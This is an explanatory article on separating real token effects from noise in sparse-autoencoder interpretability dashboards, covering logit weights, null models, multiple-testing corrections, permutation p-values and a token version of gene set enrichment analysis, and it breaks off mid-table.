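# Telling real token effects from noise in interpretability dashboards

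## What a dashboard shows and what counts as noise

An interpretability dashboard is a web page that summarises one component of a language model's internal activity. It lists the words the component makes the model more or less likely to write next, shows passages of text on which the component is strongly active, and usually includes a short label written by a person or another language model. Researchers read these pages to work out what a model has learned. Some hope to use the same components for safety. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) mentions preventing deception by autonomous AI agents as a possible application.

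Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dashboards, offers a search over 50 million such components. Anyone who looks through enough pages will find word lists that seem meaningful but aren't. Telling these apart from the real ones is partly a statistical problem, and it starts with understanding how each panel is produced.

### From an internal direction to a list of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A leading space counts, so " dashboard" and "dashboard" are different tokens. The vocabulary of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, has about 256,000 tokens. The model keeps a vector at each position in the text, which in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 is a list of 3,584 numbers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the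 residual stream, and Lieberum and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token one number, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all tokens. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, while adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

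The individual numbers inside a network are hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a unit in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt at a better set of parts. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x it computes

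f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) is a long list of activations, one for each dictionary entry, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ sets most of the list to zero. In Lieberum and colleagues' version, each entry has its own threshold, and σ leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the number of active entries.

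Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Many papers and Neuronpedia use the term "feature" instead, but Lieberum and colleagues reserve it for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent, because whether a given latent matches one is an open question. Each latent's column of W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active.

Multiplying the decoder direction d by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the latent's logit weights, W_U d. Each token's weight is the dot product of d with that token's row in the matrix, so it is large when the two vectors point the same way. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses this formula in its labelling software. Bricken and colleagues, whose SAE is at a different place in the network, include one more weight matrix and an approximation of the final rescaling. They also shift the weights so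 that the median is zero, which doesn't affect the predicted probabilities because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

The top tokens on a dashboard are those with the highest and lowest logit weights, which can be computed without running any text through the model. For the other panels, a program runs a sample of documents through the model and records the latent's activation at every token. The excerpts with the highest values become the top-activating examples, and the share of tokens with an activation above zero is the activation density. Dashboards from different groups look alike because they have a common origin. *SAEDashboard*, an open-source tool that can generate data for Neuronpedia, extends a program by Callum McDougall and was intended to replicate the visualisations that Anthropic had published.

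Sorting tokens by weight always produces a top ten, even when the direction means nothing. For example, Neuronpedia has a page for latent 2795 in a dictionary for layer 17 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The latent never activated in the text sample, but the page still lists "gfx", "Johnston", "credential", "Wag" and "roaming" among its top tokens, all with a weight of 0.06. The most negative weights are about −0.07.

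### Latent 20156

A more convincing page is Neuronpedia's entry for latent 20156. The latent belongs to a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents for the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B-IT, the version of the model that Google tuned to follow instructions. The dictionary reads the stream after layer 9. Since the numbering starts at zero, that is the tenth of 42 layers. These are the ends of its list of logit weights:

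| Most positive tokens | Weight | Most negative tokens | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Dashboard" | 2.17 | " wymien" | −0.36 |
| "Dashboard" | 2.16 | "Jews" | −0.35 |
| "dashboard" | 2.08 | " EconPapers" | −0.35 |
| " dashboard" | 2.02 | "wine" | −0.32 |
| " dashboards" | 1.60 | " păr" | −0.29 |
| "ashboard" | 1.35 | " Juifs" | −0.29 |
| " DASH" | 1.23 | "Bitter" | −0.28 |
| " Dash" | 1.20 | " bite" | −0.28 |
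| "DASH" | 1.15 | " latach" | −0.28 |
| "Dash" | 1.12 | "/*" | −0.28 |

Every token on the positive side is a form or fragment of one word, and the largest positive weight is six times the size of the largest negative one. For the inactive Llama latent, the largest positive and negative weights are about equal in size. Comparing weights within a page is safer than comparing 2.17 with 0.06, because the scale of the weights differs from model to model.

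The negative side looks like noise, because the weights are small and close together and most of the tokens are unrelated. "Wine", "Bitter" and "bite" are too little evidence to conclude that the latent suppresses words about taste. The pair "Jews" and "Juifs", the French word for Jews, looks more alarming, but words with the same meaning in two languages tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, so a direction that happens to point slightly away from one will usually point away from the other.

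The page's sample is 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, from a version of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The latent's activation density is 0.003%, which means it is active on fewer than a hundred of those tokens. Whatever the examples suggest about the latent is therefore based on very few occurrences, some of which may come from the same document.

The dashboard has two automatic labels at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "dashboard". Both labels agree with the top tokens, but the three together are fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. According to Neuronpedia's description of the second label type, the labelling model receives 24 tokens of text around the strongest activation, the most active token itself, and the top ten logits.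 The second label therefore cannot confirm the top tokens, because the model saw them before writing it. The name of the first label's method suggests that it uses pairs of tokens and activations, and Neuronpedia's older practice, according to its guide *SAE Features*, was to give the labelling model the top activations. The first label is better evidence because the text and the logit weights are obtained separately.

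Sometimes the top tokens supply the whole label. EleutherAI describes a latent that activated mostly on function words and punctuation. The labelling model found no pattern in these, but the top tokens were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, and it revised its explanation to fit them. That explanation may well be correct, but the activating text is no longer independent evidence for it. Labelling models also produce forced themes. For one latent in a Gemma 3 dictionary, Neuronpedia displays the labelling model's reasoning where a short label should be. The model had received "Lookout", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG" as active tokens and tokens from a mix of scripts as top logits, and it tried one abstract formula after another, including "Entity + Specification", to cover them all.

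Researchers can keep the two kinds of evidence apart. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write explanations from activating text alone, then had a model use each explanation to tell the latent's top tokens from random ones. The model was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Three ways a pattern can mislead

The most familiar problem is the size of the search. Each latent in a dictionary of 131,072 has a positive and a negative top-token list, and the main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 dictionaries. A coincidence with odds of one in ten thousand should turn up about 13 times among the latents of a single dictionary. If a researcher browses until something striking appears and reports only that, readers don't see the search that made the coincidence likely. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) reviews the usual ways of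 validating latents, including reading examples, scoring automatic explanations and correlating activations with a task, and finds that none of them controls the rate of false discoveries. It applies the same criticism to intervention. That is fair when someone intervenes on thousands of latents and keeps the best, but much less fair when a single intervention tests a prediction made beforehand.

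Other patterns would recur in any sample but come from the text or the architecture rather than from anything the model learned. Text has structure, and an SAE trained on a network's activations will pick up some of it. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility for their own latents. When they shuffled their model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model, many latents still responded to single words such as "file" and "nature". The decoding step also affects the results because, as *Sparse Readout Prism* points out, any reading of a hidden state in terms of tokens reflects the unembedding matrix as well as the state.

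Latent 20156 may be a partial case of this. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn incoming tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, so when the word "dashboard" enters the model, the residual stream starts out close to the row that will later score that word. An early-layer latent that only detects the word would have forms of "dashboard" as its top tokens, even if the model never used it to predict that "dashboard" comes next. An untrained network with the same shared matrix would do the same. The list is certainly not random, but it is still unclear whether the latent promotes the word in any useful sense.

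The model may also have learned an association that has no effect on what it writes. Logit weights describe only the direct path from the latent to the output. Between layer 9 and the output of Gemma-2-9B there are 32 more layers, any of which can cancel the latent's contribution or turn it into something else. Even in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, which has no later layers, the weights could overstate the effect. They might be too small to matter once multiplied by typical activations, the latent might be active only where other latents already make the same tokens extremely unlikely, or the approximation of the final rescaling might be poor. Bricken and colleagues judged that none of this happened in practice, and their judgment was supported by an experiment in which setting a latent for Arabic script to zero made the model's predictions of Arabic tokens worse. Without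 such an intervention, a dashboard can't show whether the association affects the output.

### Nulls, p-values and effect sizes

To call a pattern noise, one has to state a null, which is an explicit description of what the data would look like if the claimed effect were absent. For example, a null might be that the decoder direction is no more aligned with medical tokens than a random direction would be. Anyone can test this by drawing random directions and measuring their alignment. Saying only that the pattern is meaningless doesn't provide a null, because no prediction about the data follows from it.

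Different nulls rule out different errors. Comparing a latent's direction with random directions in the same network shows how much alignment chance produces, but not which patterns depend on training, because both use the trained unembedding matrix. Identifying those patterns requires a comparison with another network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a standard version, which applies the same method of analysis to a network with the same architecture but random weights. The paper calls this a low bar. A latent that clears it may still have no influence on the output, since none of these comparisons involves changing the latent and measuring the effect.

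The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, that the number measuring the pattern would be at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null is true. By convention, researchers reject the null and call a result significant when p is at most some threshold α, often 0.05.

The effect size is a separate quantity that measures how large the pattern is in meaningful units, for example as the average difference in logit weight between medical tokens and the rest, or as the change in a token's probability when someone switches the latent off. Menyhart, Weltz and Győrffy (2021), in *MultipleTesting.com*, warn that small and irrelevant effects become significant in very large samples. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens is such a sample, so a latent can favour capitalised tokens very slightly and the p-value can still be tiny. It would be a mistake to describe that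 latent as one for capital letters.

### Correcting for many tests

A single test at α = 0.05 has a 5% chance of producing a false positive when the null is true. With C independent tests of true nulls, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^C, which is 64% for 20 tests. Testing all 131,072 latents of the Gemma dictionary at this level would produce about 6,500 false positives if none of them had the property being tested.

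Two error rates are common for a whole set of tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the set. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the false discovery rate, or FDR, which is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of rejected nulls and V is the number rejected wrongly. If there are no rejections, the ratio counts as zero. A list of 100 latents at an FDR of 5% should contain about five false ones on average, with no indication of which ones they are. When every null is true, the two rates are equal.

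Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the FDR for screening, where the results will be investigated further and a few false positives do little harm. They consider the family-wise rate appropriate when a single false positive would make the overall conclusion wrong. Browsing a dictionary for latents worth studying is screening, but claiming that a particular latent shows a model is deceptive is much closer to the second case.

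Three rules cover most uses. Suppose a researcher tests five latents for a preference for medical tokens and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.032, 0.038 and 0.300. In the formulas below, m is the number of tests and i is the rank of a p-value, counting from the smallest.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni, α/m | Holm, α/(m − i + 1) | Benjamini–Hochberg, αi/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
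| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni rule compares every p-value to the same threshold, 0.05/5 = 0.01, and accepts only the first latent. Holm's rule starts with the smallest p-value and loosens the threshold at each step, stopping at the first failure. It accepts two latents because the second p-value, 0.011, is below its threshold of 0.0125, while the third, 0.032, is above its threshold of 0.0167. Both rules keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, but *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* notes that Holm's is uniformly more powerful, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is easy to calculate mentally.

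The Benjamini–Hochberg rule controls the FDR. It accepts every latent up to the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold. Here that is rank 4, because 0.038 is below 0.040. The third latent passes even though its p-value of 0.032 is above its own threshold of 0.030. Four latents pass in all, but with a weaker guarantee against false positives.

The original proof for this last rule assumes independent tests, but tests on latents from one dictionary are dependent because the latents' decoder directions overlap and they all use the same unembedding matrix. Menyhart and colleagues report that the usual corrections work reasonably well under weak positive correlation, and they mention a stricter variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli for arbitrary dependence. The Bonferroni and Holm rules do not require independence.

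A more common mistake is to set m too low. It should count every latent the researcher would have reported had it looked interesting, including those dismissed after a glance. Someone who scrolls through two thousand dashboards, notices one interesting latent and tests it should not set m to 1. The other valid approach is to use the browsing only to generate hypotheses, then test the chosen latent on new data.

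### P-values from shuffling

For many patterns on a dashboard no formula gives the p-value, and a permutation test takes its place. To find out whether a latent is more active on deceptive than on honest statements, say, a researcher computes the difference in average activation, then shuffles the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the statements and computes it again. After B shuffles, with b of them giving a difference at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

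p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If four of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Adding 1 to both counts includes the real arrangement of the labels, which is as likely as any shuffled one under the null hypothesis.

Using b/B instead of (b+1)/(B+1) can produce false discoveries. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) consider a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene has any effect, around 30 of them will beat every shuffle and receive a p-value of exactly zero, which remains zero after any correction for multiple testing. With the same number of shuffles, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would yield about 130 false discoveries.

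The correct formula cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles. The Bonferroni threshold for 131,072 latents is about 0.0000004, so no latent could pass without at least 2.6 million shuffles, however strong its effect.

Shuffling also assumes, as Phipson and Smyth state, that the observations are independent and identically distributed under the null. Statements drawn from separate sources may come close to meeting this assumption, but tokens don't. A shuffle that moves each token on its own treats "Dashboard", "dashboard" and "dashboards" as three separate observations, although their rows in the unembedding matrix are nearly parallel and a direction that matches one will match them all. This makes the p-value too small, sometimes by a very large factor.

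## How striking the top tokens of a meaningless direction are

The ten largest of tens of thousands of logit weights will stand out from the average whatever the latent's direction. The simplest null model for calculating how far they stand out treats the weights as independent draws from a single Gaussian distribution. This assumption is wrong in ways that matter, but it gives a first estimate from the vocabulary size alone.

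### The largest of 50,257 draws

The most likely value of the largest of N independent Gaussian draws, measured in standard deviations above the mean, is approximately

√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N))

GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The last column below covers a whole dictionary of 24,576 latents, 32 times the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model.

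| | One latent | 24,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights, N | 50,257 | 1.24 billion |
| √(2 ln N) | 4.65 | 6.47 |
| Correction | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Most likely maximum | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Median maximum | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Bonferroni threshold, α = 0.05 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

A top token 4.2 standard deviations above the mean is therefore unremarkable, although a single draw has only about a 1 in 75,000 chance of being that large. The tenth-largest weight should be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. A dashboard would show a list running from 4.2 down to 3.5 for a latent unrelated to any token.

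The Bonferroni threshold is the value that one draw exceeds with probability 0.05/N. A token at 5 standard deviations passes it if the researcher chose the latent in advance, but about 350 tokens would reach that level in a dictionary of 24,576 meaningless latents. The threshold rises slowly with the number of comparisons, and searching the whole dictionary instead of one latent adds less than two standard deviations. Reading both ends of each list doubles the comparisons, which raises the threshold to 4.9 for one latent and 6.6 for the whole dictionary.

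### Families, long vectors and rare tokens

Real logit weights are not independent draws from a single distribution, because the rows of the unembedding matrix differ in length and tend to point in similar directions. Let d be a random direction in n dimensions whose components are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/n. For a token with row w, the weight d·w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation |w|/√n, where |w| is the length of the row. The correlation between two tokens' weights is the cosine of the angle between their rows.

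Correlations between token vectors make the top tokens of a random direction look more meaningful than they are. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines tokens that differ only in spacing, capital letters or a plural ending. Merging these near duplicates would shrink Gemma 7B's vocabulary by 39% and GPT-4's by 43%. In a small model the researchers trained, the vectors of near duplicates had an average cosine of about 0.4, where 1 would mean parallel.

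Even this moderate similarity makes related tokens much more likely to appear together in the top ten. If one spelling of a word is GPT-2's top token at 4.2 standard deviations, an unrelated token has a 0.02% chance of also being in the top ten. A second spelling has about a 2% chance if its cosine with the first is 0.4, and a 38% chance if the cosine is 0.8. Similarity hardly changes the size of the largest weight, since cutting the vocabulary by 40% lowers the median maximum only from 4.2 to 4.1. The Gaussian calculation is therefore least accurate about a list's coherence, which some readers use to judge the list.

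Tokens with longer rows are also more likely to get extreme weights. If a token's row is one and a half times the typical length, its weight is about 190 times as likely to exceed 4.2 typical standard deviations. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found the same bias in GPT-2 small. They projected its token vectors onto the subspaces used by its 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Longer vectors had larger projections almost regardless of the head, with an average rank correlation of 0.73. Many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens. When they subtracted the mean vector and rescaled every token vector to the same length, the correlation fell to −0.15.

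Dividing each weight by the length of its token's row is a good way to test whether an alignment is surprising, but the result poorly reflects what the latent does. The model computes its logits from the original rows, so a long row produces a larger change.

Some rare tokens also move together. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) studied tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but almost absent from its training text, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". Each training step pushes these tokens' output vectors away from the model's average output, so the vectors end up pointing in similar directions. A latent slightly aligned with this shared direction can raise or lower hundreds of these tokens at once. Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat candidate tokens and confirmed those whose probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed 67 in GPT-2 XL and 800 in Gemma 7B, and typically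 between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary across models.

Not every rare token can lead a list. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* describes using linear programming to search for any direction in which " externalTo", another of these tokens, has the largest weight. Linear programming can prove that a set of constraints has no solution, and it showed that no such direction exists. Whether a rare token appears at the top of a list therefore depends on details of the matrix that nobody can guess from the token's frequency.

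A few stray tokens are also weak evidence that a direction is meaningless. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) extracts directions for emotions from English stories and multiplies them by Gemma's unembedding matrix. The top five tokens for "proud" are "proud", "proudly", "prou", "proudest" and "beaming". The direction for "loving" promotes "tenderness", but also "goofy" and a rare Chinese character. One odd character is not enough reason to dismiss that direction, and by the same standard a single pair of related words is not enough reason to see a pattern in an otherwise random list.

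### Four nulls for logit weights

A simulation can replace the Gaussian formula, but the researcher has to decide which properties of the real model the simulated data should keep.

| Null | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tokens | The latent's exact set of weights | Ignores all similarity between tokens |
| Uniformly random directions | The whole unembedding matrix | Ignores which directions the model uses |
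| Random directions with the activations' covariance | The matrix and the spread of real activations | May include the concept under test |
| Other latents of the same dictionary | The model, the layer and the SAE's training | Cannot show that the dictionary as a whole is meaningful |

Shuffling reassigns the latent's weights to tokens at random, so the largest weight is the same after every shuffle. A shuffle test therefore cannot show whether that weight is unusually large. It can only test whether a chosen set of tokens ranks unusually high, and its p-values are too small because shuffling separates spellings of the same word.

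Random directions avoid this problem because they are multiplied by the real matrix, with all its families and long rows. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* does this with GPT-J-6B, drawing a random direction and finding which of the 50,257 tokens has the largest dot product with it. Random directions used as a null need the same length as the latent's decoder direction, since doubling the length doubles every weight.

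In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every token embedding. With 768 dimensions, its cosine with a given token has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, and the best match among 50,257 tokens is about 0.15. Trained latents are often far above this. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares latents that respond to one token with latents that respond to several unrelated things. The average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and the embedding of its most activating token was 0.674 for the single-token group and 0.392 for the other. Neither group looks like a set of uniformly random directions, though the reported p-value, below 10⁻⁴², tests only the difference between the two groups.

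That may be easy to reach, because token vectors share a component. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.518 between a token's vector and the mean of all token vectors. A latent that pointed along the mean would therefore have an average cosine of 0.518 with the tokens without representing any particular one. Subtracting the mean before computing cosines removes most of the problem.

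Activations, too, are spread unevenly over the possible directions. To imitate them, one can subtract the average activation from each of many activation vectors, multiply each difference by a random Gaussian coefficient, and add them up. Vectors made this way have the same covariance as the real activations, so they vary most in the same directions.

This matters because the unembedding matrix amplifies some directions more than others. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into perpendicular axes, each with its own amplification factor and ranking of the vocabulary. If activations vary mainly along strongly amplified axes, random directions with the same covariance as the activations will have larger token weights than directions drawn uniformly, and the same tokens will keep appearing at the top of their lists. A similar list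 for a latent is then weak evidence of a real token effect. However, the covariance also reflects what the model has learned. If one real concept accounts for a large share of the variation, the random directions will contain it, and the test may reject a latent that represents it correctly.

Comparing a latent with others from the same dictionary instead tests whether it is unusual for a latent. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) score each latent on how similar its top ten tokens are in spelling, how similar those tokens' embeddings are, and how strongly its weights are concentrated on a few tokens. For each model, they set the cutoff for each score at the median for the dictionary two-thirds of the way through the network. On average across layers, 25.6% of latents in Gemma-2-9B pass all three cutoffs.

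This percentage does not estimate how many latents are meaningful, because half of the latents in the dictionary that supplies the medians pass each measure by construction. The measures correlate at roughly 0.6, so if the scores were jointly Gaussian, about 28% of its latents would pass all three, even if the dictionary were made entirely of random directions. Moving the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile also lowers the average pass rate from 50.5% to 10.0%. Differences between layers are better evidence, because all layers of a model share the same cutoffs. In Gemma-2, the pass rate is high in the early and late layers and lower in between, and this pattern hardly depends on the cutoffs.

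Other latents may be partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstruction error levelled off early, while its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. It also reports that the SAE still performed well when every decoder direction was forced to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Such latents could nevertheless have clean top-token lists, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to a random direction can have a cosine of nearly 0.6 with a token's row, about four times the best chance match in 768 dimensions.

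Uniformly random directions of the same length are the sensible first test for a claim about the top tokens of one latent. They need no text, take seconds to compute, and account for both families and long rows. If this test gives a positive result, directions with the activations' covariance are a useful second test.

### Latent 84955

The dashboard alone is sometimes enough for a rough test. Neuronpedia has a page for latent 84955 in a dictionary of about 262,000 latents for layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. The latent's automatic label is "dashboard development. managed dashboard projects". The table includes the minus signs that the page omits from negative weights.

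| Most positive tokens | Weight | Most negative tokens | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "VIDED" | 0.41 | "billy" | −0.42 |
| "Resol" | 0.38 | " billy" | −0.42 |
| " Resolved" | 0.37 | "trap" | −0.41 |
| " 옷" | 0.37 | "addColorStop" | −0.41 |
| "tidy" | 0.37 | "ட்டம்" | −0.40 |
| " ihren" | 0.37 | " Bloc" | −0.40 |
| "Suy" | 0.37 | " Tub" | −0.39 |
| " 깔" | 0.36 | " Billy" | −0.37 |
| " enlev" | 0.36 | " identifica" | −0.37 |
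| "Ip" | 0.36 | " Slab" | −0.36 |

None of the positive tokens is related to dashboards, and the largest is no further from zero than the largest negative one. A random direction d is exactly as likely as its opposite, −d, so over many random directions the two ends of the list are equally extreme, however unequal the token vectors are and however many spellings each word has. Any single direction will show some difference. With independent weights, one end exceeds the other by more than 20% in about one random direction in twenty. The difference is about 2% for latent 84955, while the positive end of latent 20156, the "dashboard" latent described earlier, is six times the size of its negative end.

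The weights also fall off down the list about as fast as a Gaussian predicts. For Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, the Gaussian formula and its counterpart for lower ranks put the largest weight at 4.6 standard deviations and the tenth largest at 4.0, a predicted ratio of about 1.15. The actual ratio is 1.14 at the positive end and 1.17 at the negative end, compared with nearly 2 among the positive tokens of latent 20156.

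If the negative end is noise, we can also estimate the standard deviation from its largest weight, as 0.42/4.6, or about 0.09. "VIDED" is then about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 5.1 for this one latent and far below the threshold for the whole dictionary.

Three of the ten most negative tokens are forms of "billy", which is no better evidence of suppression than "Jews" and "Juifs" were for latent 20156.

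The label must have another source, presumably text that activated the latent and was given to the labelling model. The page shows no such text. The latent's activation density rounds to 0.000% across the page's sample of 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each (about 122 million tokens), with the note "No Known Activations". The label could still be correct, but nothing on the page supports it.

### What the comparison of the two ends misses

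A constant shift in all the weights can make one end of the list look stronger than the other without affecting the model's predictions. This can happen wherever token vectors share a large component. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.518 between token vectors in GPT-2 small. If those vectors all had the same length, this would imply a typical shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is enough to make one end of a random direction's list a third larger than the other. The weights therefore need centring before the two ends are compared.

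On Neuronpedia's page for latent 37828 in a dictionary for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, the top positive weights are all about 0.07 and belong to " Contest", " Gut" and pieces of punctuation. The most negative weight is −0.13. Adding 0.03 to every weight would make the two extremes equal in size, at 0.10 and −0.10, so the difference alone is weak evidence that the latent suppresses anything in particular. Most of the negative tokens are fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo identify as a common kind of under-trained token. A slight alignment with the direction these tokens share would explain the list.

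The latent is nonetheless active on 0.598% of the sample, or about 7,700 of 1.28 million tokens, and its label is "guidance on how to". A latent for giving instructions would probably affect the content and structure of a whole answer, which may not involve promoting any particular word.

A latent can still be meaningful when its largest positive and negative weights are equal in size. It might promote one family of words and suppress another equally strongly. It might also raise several hundred medical terms by one standard deviation each, without any of them appearing in the top ten. Skewness and kurtosis, which measure the asymmetry and tail heaviness of the weight distribution, use more of the data than the largest value at each end does.

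Most seriously, the list of top tokens omits any effect that passes through later layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example in which applying the unembedding matrix to GPT-Neo-2.7B's intermediate states produces no interpretable predictions before layer 21. A list of unrelated tokens from an early layer may therefore mean only that the matrix is unsuited to reading that layer.

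Liu and Deng's results for Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. Unlike Gemma 2, this model has separate matrices for input and output tokens. In its first layers, almost no latents have coherent top tokens by the usual calculation. Many do when Liu and Deng instead multiply the direction that activates the latent by the input matrix, which shows the tokens the latent detects.

Other latents change which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. Liu and Deng identified such latents by analyzing weights. Switching them off changed the attention pattern far more than switching off other latents with decoder directions of about the same length. These latents can affect what the model writes even if their top tokens are as random as those of latent 84955.

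## Testing sets of tokens with a method from genomics

A latent can raise the logits of several hundred medical terms slightly without any of them reaching its top ten. To detect this, a test has to use the whole list of logit weights and treat the medical terms as a group. Genomics researchers had the same problem in the early 2000s. They measured the activity of thousands of genes at once and looked at the few that differed most between, say, tumours and healthy tissue. Often no single gene remained significant after correction for multiple testing, or many did but had no clear theme. One solution was to test whole sets of genes that biologists already knew worked together.

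### Gene set enrichment analysis

*Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) describes the best-known version of this test, usually called GSEA. The researcher starts with measurements of gene activity in tissue samples from two groups, and with a set S of genes chosen in advance.

1. Rank all N genes by r, the correlation between a gene's activity and group membership.
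2. Walk down the list while keeping a running sum. Each gene in S adds |r|^p, divided by the total of |r|^p over the set. Each gene outside S subtracts 1/(N − N_S), where N_S is the number of genes in S. The sum therefore starts and ends at zero.
3. Take the sum's largest deviation from zero, positive or negative, as the enrichment score.
4. Shuffle the group labels among the samples 1,000 times, and each time rank the genes again and recompute the score. Comparing the real score with the shuffled scores of the same sign gives the p-value.
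5. Divide each score by the average shuffled score of the same sign for that set, so that large and small sets become comparable. To estimate the false discovery rate at a cutoff, divide the share of shuffled scores that pass it by the share of real scores that pass.

Suppose a list has ten genes, and the three genes in a set rank first, second and fifth. With p = 0, each gene in the set adds 1/3 to the running sum and every other gene subtracts 1/7. The sum reaches 0.67 at the second gene, falls to 0.38, then peaks at the fifth gene at 0.71, which is the enrichment score. For step 5, if 2% of shuffled scores and 10% of real scores pass a cutoff, the estimated FDR is 2/10, or 20%.

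The exponent p can change whether a set appears significant. An early version of the method used p = 0 and gave high scores to sets that clustered in the middle of the list. In a comparison of male and female cells, a set of genes related to immune-cell receptors had a p-value of 0.023 although it was not concentrated at either end. With p = 1, which gives more weight to genes with stronger correlations, the p-value rose to 0.54. The same error can occur with token sets, because a token whose row in the unembedding matrix is short gets a weight near zero from almost any direction. A set of such tokens will therefore cluster in the middle of almost every latent's list.

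Using the whole list can reveal effects that a short list misses. In muscle from people with diabetes, the genes for oxidative phosphorylation, a process that supplies cells with energy, were on average only 20% less active than in healthy people. GSEA detected this difference with a p-value of 0.008 and an FDR of 0.04. Counting how many of these genes were among the most changed genes gave a p-value of 0.08 and an FDR of 0.50.

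Sets may also replicate better than individual genes. Subramanian and colleagues compared two studies of lung cancer, from Boston and Michigan, in which no single gene was significantly associated with patients' outcomes. The 100 genes most correlated with a poor outcome in each study had only 12 in common. GSEA found 8 significant sets in one study and 11 in the other, and about half of them matched. However, the FDR threshold was 0.25, which allows a quarter of the reported sets to be false.

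### The token version

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) applies the idea to a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using logit weights instead of correlations and sets of tokens instead of sets of genes.

They first sorted latents by the shape of their logit weight distributions, using the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian.

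| Class | Shape of the distribution | What the latents seem to do |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Promote a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Partition | High standard deviation, right skew, low kurtosis | Divide the vocabulary by leading space or capital letter |
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 | Promote a set, such as digits or a verb form |
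| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Lower the logits of a set |

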